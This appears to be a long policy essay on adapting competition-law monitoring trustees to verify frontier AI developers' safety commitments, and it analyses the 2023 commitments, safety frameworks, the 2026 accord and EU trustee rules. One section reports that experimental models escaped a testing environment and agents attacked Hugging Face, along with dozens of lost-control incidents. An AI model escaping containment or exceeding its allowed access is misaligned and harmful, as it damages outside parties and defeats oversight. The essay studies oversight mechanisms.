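# Monitoring trustees as a way to verify AI developers' safety commitments

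## What is a monitoring trustee, and which AI safety promises would it check?

A monitoring trustee is an independent person or firm that checks, for a competition authority or a court, whether a company keeps the promises that settled its case. The company pays the trustee, but the trustee reports to the authority. Trustees are usually appointed in merger cases. Suppose two supermarket chains want to merge, and in a dozen towns they own the only two large stores. The authority allows the merger on the condition, which competition lawyers call a remedy, that the merged company sell one store in each of those towns to a rival. Finding a buyer takes months, and meanwhile the company has a reason to let the stores decay, since whoever buys them will compete with it. It could move the best managers elsewhere or stop repairing the freezers. So the authority approves a trustee, often an accounting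 or consulting firm, which visits the stores, reads their accounts, talks to the managers and reports regularly until the sale closes.

The authority could do all this itself, but its lawyers and economists move on to the next case, few of them know how to run a supermarket, and the company knows far more about its own conduct than any official does. A trustee, paid by the company, narrows that gap in knowledge. The gap is widest for behavioural remedies, where a company promises to act in a certain way for years, such as supplying rivals on fair terms. Structural remedies change who owns what, usually through a sale like the one above, and leave much less to monitor once the sale closes.

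Nearly all AI safety promises are about conduct. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been making these promises since 2023, mostly with no one outside the company responsible for checking that they are kept.

### What the developers have promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. They would also help outsiders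 report flaws, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study the harms AI might do to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

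The next set came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. The organisations also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to keep developing and deploying a model only if they assessed that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguard could keep the risk below them, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

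That promise is strong on paper, but the provisions for outside scrutiny are much weaker. Signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their models and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company could satisfy this provision by explaining that no outsiders are involved. Signatories could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially valuable information, but they still agreed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

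*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Ten of them were among the sixteen original signatories at Seoul. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, are not listed, although METR may have left out documents that it did not regard as frontier safety policies. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for changing the framework later. The more demanding elements are less common. Nine frameworks have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight have conditions for halting development, and seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capability during tests, which evaluators call elicitation.

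The strength of the wording varies too. OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy certain models until it has dealt with their risks, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A monitor could catch OpenAI breaking its commitment, but it is hard to see what would count as breaking xAI's statement. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so their promises are no longer purely voluntary, though each developer still sets most of its own thresholds.

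On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already taking some of its measures or had promised them before. Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), and federal legislation was stuck. The signatories did accept that it might one day make sense to turn the steps into law.

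The accord has four layers, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives most of their wording. First, each company is to run "robust internal controls" that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The signatories named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and added that models must not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work. Third, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether they work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and, according to the fuller account in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), makes sure that the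 company fixes any problems found.

In September none of this had a date. The dates came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five of them, which fit the four layers like this:

| Layer of the accord | What each company agreed to do, and by when |
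|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The board date is less firm than the others. In the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its committee meet. There is a deadline for hiring the auditors but none for finishing their work. The signatories also did not define "independent", and by November a professional auditor was asking for rules to govern his profession in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026).

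This external auditor is the closest thing to a monitoring trustee that developers have promised so far. The company hires and pays it, and it examines the company's conduct from the inside. But it reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas the supermarket trustee reports to the authority that imposed the condition.

### Three kinds of promise

How hard a promise is to check depends more on what kind of promise it is than on which document it comes from. Some promises are to carry out a step, some are to maintain a condition, and some are to reach a sound judgement about risk.

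Some promises commit a company to carrying out a step, such as hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026. A trustee would ask for the signed contract and check the date, which might take an afternoon. The trustee would then know that the company had kept its word, but almost nothing about whether the auditor was competent or had access to anything important. Publishing a safety framework is also a step, and because published frameworks are public, METR could count them without anyone's permission.

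A company can break a promise to maintain a condition on any day. One such promise is the 2023 commitment on model weights, in which the companies said they would have cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards protecting weights they had not released. A company might restrict access to its weights properly in March, then give access to a hundred more engineers in June because a launch is running late. An inspection in March would miss this. To check compliance over the whole year, a monitor needs access logs, repeat visits at times the company did not choose, and staff who are willing to talk. Trustees in merger cases already do similar work when they check that a store is kept in good repair until it is sold.

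The companies committed to "investing in" safeguards. A company with a large security budget would keep the letter of that promise even if its model were stolen. Anyone who hired a trustee to check the promise would first have to specify in writing whether it requires spending on security or effective protection.

In the version of its Preparedness Framework that METR compared, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" when it can give a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Keeping this promise requires sound judgement about what the model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI makes both judgements itself. A monitor could confirm that the tests took place, that the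 right people reviewed them, and that the safeguards were switched on at launch, but OpenAI's conclusion could still be wrong. To check the conclusion, the monitor would have to repeat some of the tests or examine the reasoning closely, and would need its own view of how much risk is too much. Under the Seoul commitment on deployment, each organisation likewise assesses its own models against thresholds it has set itself.

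A single clause can combine all three. Under the accord, hiring the external auditor is a step. The auditor then assesses a condition, which is whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Whether the intended controls are good enough is a judgement about risk, and the signatories did not ask the auditor to make it. The internal controls are supposed to be "robust", but an auditor who followed the text could truthfully report that weak controls were operating as intended. I think this is the most important gap in the accord's wording, more important than the missing dates.

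### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check a whole set of these promises from the outside. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They used the commitments' own words to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched what each company had itself published up to 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team blamed much of the disagreement on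 the vagueness of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Of the other companies whose leaders later signed the September 2026 accord, Meta scored 66.7% and Nvidia 50.0%, while xAI has no score because it had not signed in 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places.

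The companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators. The 17% average appears in the study's summary and matches the individual company scores, but one passage of the study puts it at 22.9%.

These numbers describe what companies had published by the end of 2024, before most of the promises in the accord existed, and they do not show how well anyone guards model weights in December 2026. Even for 2024, they measure only disclosure. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public proof, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect weights, because the description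 would help a thief. A zero on weight security could therefore mean that a company had poor security or that it had good security and did not disclose it, and public documents are not enough to determine which.

High scores need the same caution. The commitment on watermarking had the best average, 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. Every company got the point for joining a forum for sharing information, since all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only seven got the point for a forum that actually shares information about risks. Outsiders can check who belongs to a forum much more easily than what its members tell each other privately.

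Public evidence works well for checking steps that leave a public trace. It is poor evidence that a condition held all year, and for a judgement about risk, it is usually the company's own account of why its judgement was right. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the design of the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for monitoring compliance. They recommend more precise promises and more disclosure, such as a report from each company six months after it signs.

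Disclosure would help with much of this, but it is not enough for model weights, because some of the evidence about how they are protected should stay secret. Model weights are therefore the strongest case for something like a trustee, who could read the access logs in confidence and tell an authority whether the safeguards were working, without publishing how they work. The fullest version of such access is an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Even then, a trustee who found strong safeguards could not tell whether the company would have built them without the promise, though that may not matter to an authority that only wants the weights protected.

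## How does a monitoring trustee work, from appointment to final report?

The European Commission, which reviews the largest mergers in the EU, sets out what its trustees do in two public documents. Its Remedies Notice (European Commission, 2008) is guidance on which commitments it accepts from merging companies and how they must carry them out. Its model mandate, from December 2013, is a template for the contract that sets a trustee's tasks, powers, pay and reporting duties. *EU Competition Law* (European Commission, 2014), a collection of merger rules, reprints the model mandate together with a model set of commitments. The two models are not binding, and companies adapt them to the case, but they show what the Commission normally expects.

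### Appointment

Suppose the two supermarket chains that have to sell a dozen stores are in the EU, and the Commission has just cleared their merger. The company has two weeks to propose one or more candidates for monitoring trustee. It must also send the full draft mandate and an outline of how the trustee would do the work. The Commission can approve or reject the candidates, and it can change the mandate. If it approves several, the company picks one. If it rejects them all, the company has a week to propose at least two new candidates. If the Commission rejects those too, it nominates a trustee whom the company must appoint.

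So the company proposes the first candidates but cannot veto the final choice. It also has little to gain from stalling, because the model commitments forbid it to complete the merger of the two chains until the trustee is in place.

A candidate must be independent of the company, qualified for the job and free of conflicts of interest. Besides auditing and consulting firms, the Commission considers people who have worked in the industry, provided they have the resources. It will not accept the company's own auditors. Vande Walle notes in *Remedies in EU Merger Control* that, in practice, only a handful of people and firms offer trustee services.

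### What the mandate says

Only the company and the trustee sign the mandate, but the trustee works for and reports to the European Commission, its principal. The Commission's *Best Practice Guidelines*, which accompanied the first model texts in 2003, describe a relationship among all three that is "not a traditional trusteeship". The Commission may give the trustee any order or instruction that helps to ensure compliance, while the company may not give it instructions.

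**Conflicts of interest.** The trustee lists its existing relationships with the company in an annex. While the mandate runs, the trustee, its team and its partner firms may not take jobs or board seats with the company, or accept other work or investments that might create a conflict. The model exempts ordinary business that is material to neither side, so a large accounting firm could keep doing small routine jobs for the supermarket chain. For a year afterwards, team members need the Commission's approval to work for the company, and this period can run to three years if the company has made promises about its conduct over several years. The model applies this restriction only to team members and not to the firm that employs them, which seems an odd gap, since the firm may have more to gain from the company's future business than any one employee does.

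The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1033/2008* (2008) allows companies' commitments to include an independent trustee, paid for by the companies. The model mandate leaves the fee for the company and the trustee to negotiate. The fee must not impede the trustee's independence or effectiveness, and the fee structure needs the Commission's approval. The Commission could therefore block an obviously bad arrangement, such as a bonus for favourable reports.

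**Access.** The trustee gets "full and complete access" to the books, records, documents, staff, sites and technical information that it needs for its duties. The company must supply copies on request and give the trustee an office on its premises. If the trustee needs a specialist, such as a refrigeration engineer, it can hire one at the company's expense. The company must approve the choice, but the Commission can overrule a refusal. The company also covers the trustee's legal liabilities, unless the trustee has acted in bad faith or with serious carelessness.

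**Replacement.** A company can dismiss a trustee only for good cause, such as a conflict of interest, and with the Commission's prior approval, so it cannot remove one because it dislikes the reports. The Commission can also require a replacement for good cause, after hearing both the trustee and the company. A trustee who wants to resign needs good cause too, and must stay until a successor has all the relevant information.

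### Monitoring and reporting

The trustee's first report contains a detailed work plan. In the supermarket case, the trustee would check that the company keeps funding the twelve stores according to their existing business plans, leaves their commercial strategy alone, and takes reasonable steps to keep key staff. It would also make sure that the stores' confidential information, such as planned prices, does not reach the rest of the company. This can mean disconnecting the stores from the company's central computer network, as far as they can operate without it.

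The trustee can learn much of this from documents and visits, but outsiders often know things that the company would prefer not to disclose. The Commission therefore publishes the trustee's contact details, and the company has to tell potential buyers who the trustee is. A buyer who suspects that the company has left an expensive lease out of the sale documents can call the trustee, who discusses the matter with both sides and reports to the Commission. Davidson (2018), a retired attorney who worked on antitrust remedies at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes the same work in American cases. He writes that buyers and sellers of divested businesses have no economic reason to trust each other. In his judgement as an insider, relying on an impartial trustee has generally been quicker, cheaper and more effective than an FTC investigation.

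The trustee reports to the Commission within 15 days of the end of each month, unless the Commission agrees to another schedule. The reports cover how the stores are performing, any problems or breaches, progress towards a sale, and the work ahead. The trustee sends the company a non-confidential version at the same time. If the trustee concludes on reasonable grounds that the company is breaking its commitments, it must tell the Commission promptly in writing rather than wait for the next monthly report. The Commission can also ask for an extra report at any time, in writing or by phone.

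When the company finds a buyer, the trustee has a week to give the Commission a reasoned opinion on whether the buyer is suitable and independent, and whether the stores will be viable under the new owner. After the sale, the trustee checks that the stores have changed hands and confirms this in a final report. Its job ends only when the Commission discharges it in writing. The Commission can call the trustee back if it later appears that the company did not fully carry out the remedy, and can ask the company for information for ten years.

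### What the trustee may not decide

Suppose the trustee finds that the company has cancelled freezer repairs in three of the stores. It can propose that the company reinstate the repairs by a certain date. If the company doesn't, the trustee proposes measures to the Commission. The trustee cannot fine the company, rule that it has broken its commitments, approve a buyer or rewrite the remedy, because those decisions belong to the Commission. The Commission can impose fines or revoke its approval of the merger if the company fails to take the steps needed to carry out the remedy. If the company fails to make the required sale, the approval no longer applies, and the Commission may be able to order the company to undo the merger.

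The trustee has some direct powers over the business for sale. It decides whether the company may keep certain confidential information, and in some cases it votes the company's shares in that business and replaces directors whom the company appointed. The company agrees to these powers in the commitments it offers. Its agreement is legally required because the Commission cannot impose conditions on a merger approval unilaterally, but the company is under pressure to agree because the Commission may prohibit the merger if it doesn't offer enough.

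Outside mergers, the Commission can issue a prohibition decision, which orders a company to stop breaking competition law. Tosini and Whelan (2025), in *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, found that the Commission has appointed no monitoring trustee in such a decision since its first Microsoft case. A 2007 judgment in that case held that the Commission could not delegate investigative powers to the trustee or make Microsoft pay for the trustee.

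The same merger may also involve a hold-separate manager and a divestiture trustee. The hold-separate manager runs the twelve stores from day to day, in the stores' interest rather than the company's. The company appoints this manager, normally the person already in charge of the business, and the monitoring trustee supervises. A divestiture trustee takes over the sale only if the company fails to find a buyer in time, normally around six months under the 2003 guidelines. The divestiture trustee then has sole authority to sell the stores, with no minimum price, within a further three to six months. That threat gives the company a good reason to find its own buyer first. One firm can serve as both monitoring and divestiture trustee. An AI developer's promise to test its models or guard its weights doesn't involve selling a business, so only the monitoring role carries over directly.

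### Trustees and monitors in other jurisdictions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the French Autorité de la concurrence use trustees much as the Commission does. In the United States, the FTC appoints monitors under its own orders, and courts appoint them under judgments. These judgments include consent decrees, which are court orders that the parties have agreed to and that a court can enforce by punishing breaches as contempt. In a few technology cases, courts have set up technical committees, which are panels of experts that help enforce the judgment. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual orders differ.

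| Form | Who selects | Who pays | Who receives the reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU monitoring trustee | Company proposes, Commission approves or, as a last resort, nominates | Company | Commission; company gets a non-confidential copy | The commitments and the trustee's contact details |
| UK monitoring trustee | Company proposes, CMA approves | Company | CMA | The company's undertakings or the CMA's order |
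| French trustee | Company proposes, Autorité approves | Company | Autorité | The commitments, with the decision |
| US agency-appointed monitor | FTC, usually with the company's consent | Company | FTC | The order, often with the monitor's contract |
| US court-appointed monitor | Court, usually from names that the parties suggest | Company | Government and, in some cases, the court | The judgment and sometimes the reports |
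| US technical committee | Government and company each have a say, court appoints | Company | Government enforcers | The judgment, but little of the committee's work |

The company pays the monitor in every row, but how much say it has over who gets the job varies. Monitors in these systems don't normally report to the company's own board, whereas the auditors in the September 2026 accord will. The public sees what the company promised but rarely sees evidence that it kept the promise. This secrecy makes it easier for a company to hand over sensitive documents, but outsiders have to trust that the authority reads the reports and acts on them.

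According to an older guide from the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which enforces competition law, consent decrees will ordinarily provide for a selling trustee, the counterpart of the EU's divestiture trustee.

### What official reviews found

*Merger Remedies Study* (Kopke, Kraak and colleagues, 2005), the largest review of EU merger remedies, examined 40 of the 91 mergers that the Commission approved with commitments between 1996 and 2000. It covered 96 remedies and drew on interviews with 145 people who had played different parts in carrying them out. In cases that required a sale, 60% of the trustees took up their posts more than a month after the Commission's decision, a delay that would leave the supermarkets without independent monitoring for that time.

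All 40 decisions came before the Commission published its first remedies notice in 2001 and its first model mandate in 2003, so the delays are weak evidence about trustees today. According to Vande Walle, the Commission incorporated the study's lessons into its later Remedies Notice, under which companies normally cannot complete a merger until they have appointed a trustee.

The team also rated how well 85 of the remedies had protected competition. Vande Walle reports that it judged 57% effective, 24% partly effective and 7% ineffective, and could not classify the rest. Commission staff were assessing the Commission's own work, mostly from interviews, and they called the ratings only "a first indication". The ratings cover the whole remedy, including the choice of what to sell and to whom, so they don't measure how much the trustees contributed.

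The CMA also reviews its past remedies through case studies. Its *Merger remedy evaluations 2019 Appendices* (2019) set out the method and summarise the remedies from merger inquiries that reported between April 1999 and March 2019. Case studies help explain how a particular remedy went wrong, but are less useful for estimating how often a trustee prevents trouble.

A newer study for the Commission covers cases about anticompetitive agreements and abuse of market power rather than mergers. Tosini and Whelan, two of its authors, report that the team collected 108 decisions from 2003 to 2022 and studied twelve important ones in depth. Companies fully implemented three quarters of the remedies in those twelve cases, but fewer than half of the remedies were fully effective. Tosini and Whelan suspect the Commission did not always design remedies to suit their objectives.

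I think this gap matters more for using trustees elsewhere than the late appointments of the 1990s do. A trustee can make sure that a company keeps its promise, but keeping a badly designed promise will not help much. The auditors under the September 2026 accord face the same limit. Twelve cases are a small sample, though, and the team chose them for their importance rather than at random.

The study still recommends using trustees more. According to Law360's *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies*, the study suggests that the Commission appoint one by default. The consortium behind the study included a working monitoring trustee, Thomas Hoehn. He knows the job from experience, but his profession would also benefit from the recommendation.

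### Why conduct is harder to monitor than a sale

A promise to supply rivals on fair terms may run for ten years, whereas a sale is over in months. The trustee has to decide what "fair" means as products and prices change, and what the company would have charged if it didn't want to hurt its rivals. The company's ordinary business interests may conflict with the promise for as long as it lasts.

Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Fixing the Fix* (2025) describes how companies without strong oversight may use loopholes, delay, or follow a remedy's wording while ignoring its purpose. For example, a supplier could charge a rival the agreed price but answer its technical questions three weeks late. Each late answer might have an innocent explanation, so a trustee would have to see many of them before it could show a pattern.

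The evidence on results is thin but points the same way. In the 2005 study, access remedies did worst. These require a company to let others use something it controls, such as a network or a technology. The team rated only five of them and found two effective. In the twelve cases of the 2025 study, purely behavioural remedies did worse than those with some structural element. Vande Walle also describes work by the economist John Kwoka on American mergers, in which prices rose by an average of 5.65% when the remedy was a sale and 13.33% when it was a promise about conduct. The second figure is based on two mergers, and FTC officials objected that Kwoka's whole sample was small and unrepresentative.

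For this reason, American and European authorities prefer sales. Competition Policy International (2020) reports that the US Justice Department reaffirmed its preference because conduct remedies are harder and more expensive to monitor and enforce. Yet the Commission has not always appointed a trustee where monitoring is hardest. Tosini and Whelan found trustees in every case settled with a structural remedy, but in only about half of those settled with purely behavioural remedies. Some of the other half may not have needed a trustee, since anybody can check, for example, whether a company has deleted a clause from its standard contract.

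In its merger guidance, the European Commission warns that promises about conduct often need a great deal of monitoring. Without effective monitoring, it regards them as "mere declarations of intention", and it may reject a remedy that can't be monitored properly. For long-running promises, it often requires fast-track arbitration as well as a trustee, so that the companies the remedy is meant to protect can enforce it themselves. This works because a rival that gets bad terms usually notices and has money at stake. People put at risk by a badly tested AI model may not know that the developer skipped a test, so a trustee checking safety promises would get far less help from outsiders.

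## Whom would the trustee answer to if the promise is voluntary?

The supermarkets' trustee can't punish a company that stops repairing its freezers, but it reports to an authority that can. The European Commission's decision made the company's commitments binding, so a breach can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In the United States, a monitor can likewise report breaches of a consent decree, which a court can punish as contempt.

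The September 2026 accord has no such authority behind it. If an auditor found that a developer had switched off its monitoring for a month, the developer's board committee might act on the report, but the accord doesn't require anyone to tell a regulator, and the developer would face no fine.

### Why detection alone deters little

A company that thinks only about money comes out ahead by breaking a promise when

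G > p × q × F

where G is what it gains from the breach, p is the probability that someone detects the breach, q is the probability that an authority acts once it knows, and F is the penalty. A trustee mainly raises p. Suppose a developer could gain $100 million by skipping a set of tests and launching a model two months early. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | p | q | F | Expected cost of the breach |
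|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise, no trustee | 0.2 | 0.5 | $500 million | $50 million |
| Binding promise, with a trustee | 0.9 | 0.5 | $500 million | $225 million |
| Voluntary promise, with a trustee | 0.9 | 0.02 | $500 million | $9 million |
| Binding promise with a small fine, with a trustee | 0.9 | 0.5 | $1 million | $0.45 million |

When the promise is binding and the penalty is serious, the trustee makes skipping the tests unprofitable. When the promise is voluntary, the same trustee still catches nine breaches in ten, but skipping the tests remains profitable by a wide margin. A small fine works no better, because even if detection and action were both certain, the developer would pay $1 million to gain $100 million.

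Even without a fine, a developer that broke a safety promise might lose customers or staff. If its business depends on trust, that loss could cost it more than any regulator's fine. But customers can only react to what they know, and the accord's auditor reports to the board in private.

The formula also treats every breach as a calculated gamble, but many result from accidents or confusion. A company that wants to keep its promise but has lost track of what its engineers are doing will welcome a monitor's warning, whether or not it faces a penalty. But someone still has to act on the warning, and OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that this isn't guaranteed.

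### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has already made safety promises to two public authorities that can take it to court, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments.

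California's terms are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI that October. On safety and security, the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the corporation must publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

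The memorandum names no monitor, but it contains something close to a trustee's payment terms. The attorney general may hire experts, and the nonprofit must reimburse the cost. This covers only the review of certain corporate changes, such as a change of control, for which OpenAI must give 21 days' notice. The memorandum doesn't provide for paying anyone to check whether the safety committee is doing its job. Extending the reimbursement clause to the safety promises would give California most of what it needs for a monitoring trustee.

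The memorandum also sets no penalty for breach. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, so California would probably have to win an order requiring OpenAI to comply, and OpenAI would risk contempt only if it then disobeyed that order. However, the attorney general reserved all his other rights, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

OpenAI had also promised to add, within a year, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, filled that seat on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, as the critical *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) records. It is much harder to tell whether the safety committee really oversees anything. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But the committee's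 members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help it oversee the company.

The promise was tested in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment. About 700 AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

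In the formula, p was only part of the problem. People inside OpenAI had seen part of what was going wrong, but nobody with the power to stop the tests did so. The safety committee had that power, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone had told it. A trustee with access to the same warnings and a duty to report them to California within days might have made a difference, but only if officials there had understood the reports.

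Instead, both attorneys general had to investigate afterwards. California served a subpoena on 30 September. Delaware followed, a year after it had approved the restructuring, as *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI gave it little in response to its subpoenas, namely public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively and shared information. If California is right, the episode is a good argument for settling a monitor's access in advance, as the Commission's model mandate does.

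This way of giving the trustee a principal would work for few developers other than OpenAI. No charity controls Google, Meta or Nvidia, so no attorney general could have obtained the same promises from them by threatening to block a restructuring.

### Deception claims and court settlements

Consumer-protection law applies to every developer. A company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers, even if it didn't have to promise them. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* applied this reasoning to the 2023 commitments, noting that the FTC can act against deceptive practices and that the testing and reporting the companies had promised would produce documents it could use as evidence.

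The FTC usually ends such a case with an order that the company accepts. The order can require outside assessments for years, as the one against Facebook did, and the FTC can then seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. It generally can't seek a civil penalty for a first deception. So the FTC would have to catch a developer in one misleading claim before it could impose a monitor to prevent the next. Reports surfaced at the end of September 2026 that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers, as Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

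States have similar laws. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, rather than over the memorandum. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how well it controlled its tests. OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that every major AI lab has met the same problem and that the suit appears to single out one company, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

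California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit corporation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The total would be far larger if the court instead counted, for instance, each person a misleading statement reached. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's dangers to its users, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

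The court order California is seeking, which would make OpenAI change its practices, may matter more than the money. Cases like this often settle, and the two sides could agree to a consent decree with a court-appointed monitor who reports to the attorney general. If OpenAI violated the decree, a judge could impose contempt fines that grow until it complied. A decree is only a possibility, since California filed the case less than three weeks ago, and it would bind only OpenAI, and only on the conduct at issue in the case.

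### Contracts with governments, investors and insurers

A government agency that buys a developer's models can write the developer's safety promises into the contract. The agency could require the developer to pay for a monitor the agency approves. A developer that broke its promises could lose the contract, and if it had falsely certified compliance, it could owe triple damages under the US False Claims Act. Agencies already let some contractors caught in misconduct keep their right to bid if they accept an independent monitor. There seems to be no public example of an agency using such a monitor to check a frontier developer's safety framework.

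In a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, OpenAI proposed a procurement gate, a condition on federal purchases. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on the blueprint, points out that the gate relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. Making a customer the principal is also a problem because an agency that has come to depend on a model won't be keen to cancel the contract, which lowers q when the developer is most important.

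Investors and insurers could also appoint monitors. Banks that finance a power station commonly rely on an independent engineer, paid by the borrower, and release the loan in stages as the engineer certifies the work. A lender to an AI developer could likewise release money only as a monitor certifies the security of model weights, and an insurer could refuse to pay claims if the developer had skipped agreed tests. Again, there seems to be no public case of a frontier developer accepting such terms. Lenders, investors and insurers would also care about their own losses. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond that amount, and a shareholder may profit from the early launch that the promise was supposed to prevent.

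### Laws that require reports and audits

A statute covers every company above its threshold, and it doesn't depend on a restructuring, a lawsuit or a willing customer. Three American states now have one for frontier developers. In the EU, the AI Act sets binding duties, and developers can show that they meet them by following its voluntary Code of Practice.

| Law or code | Status in early December 2026 | Reports | Outside checks |
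|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework; safety incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
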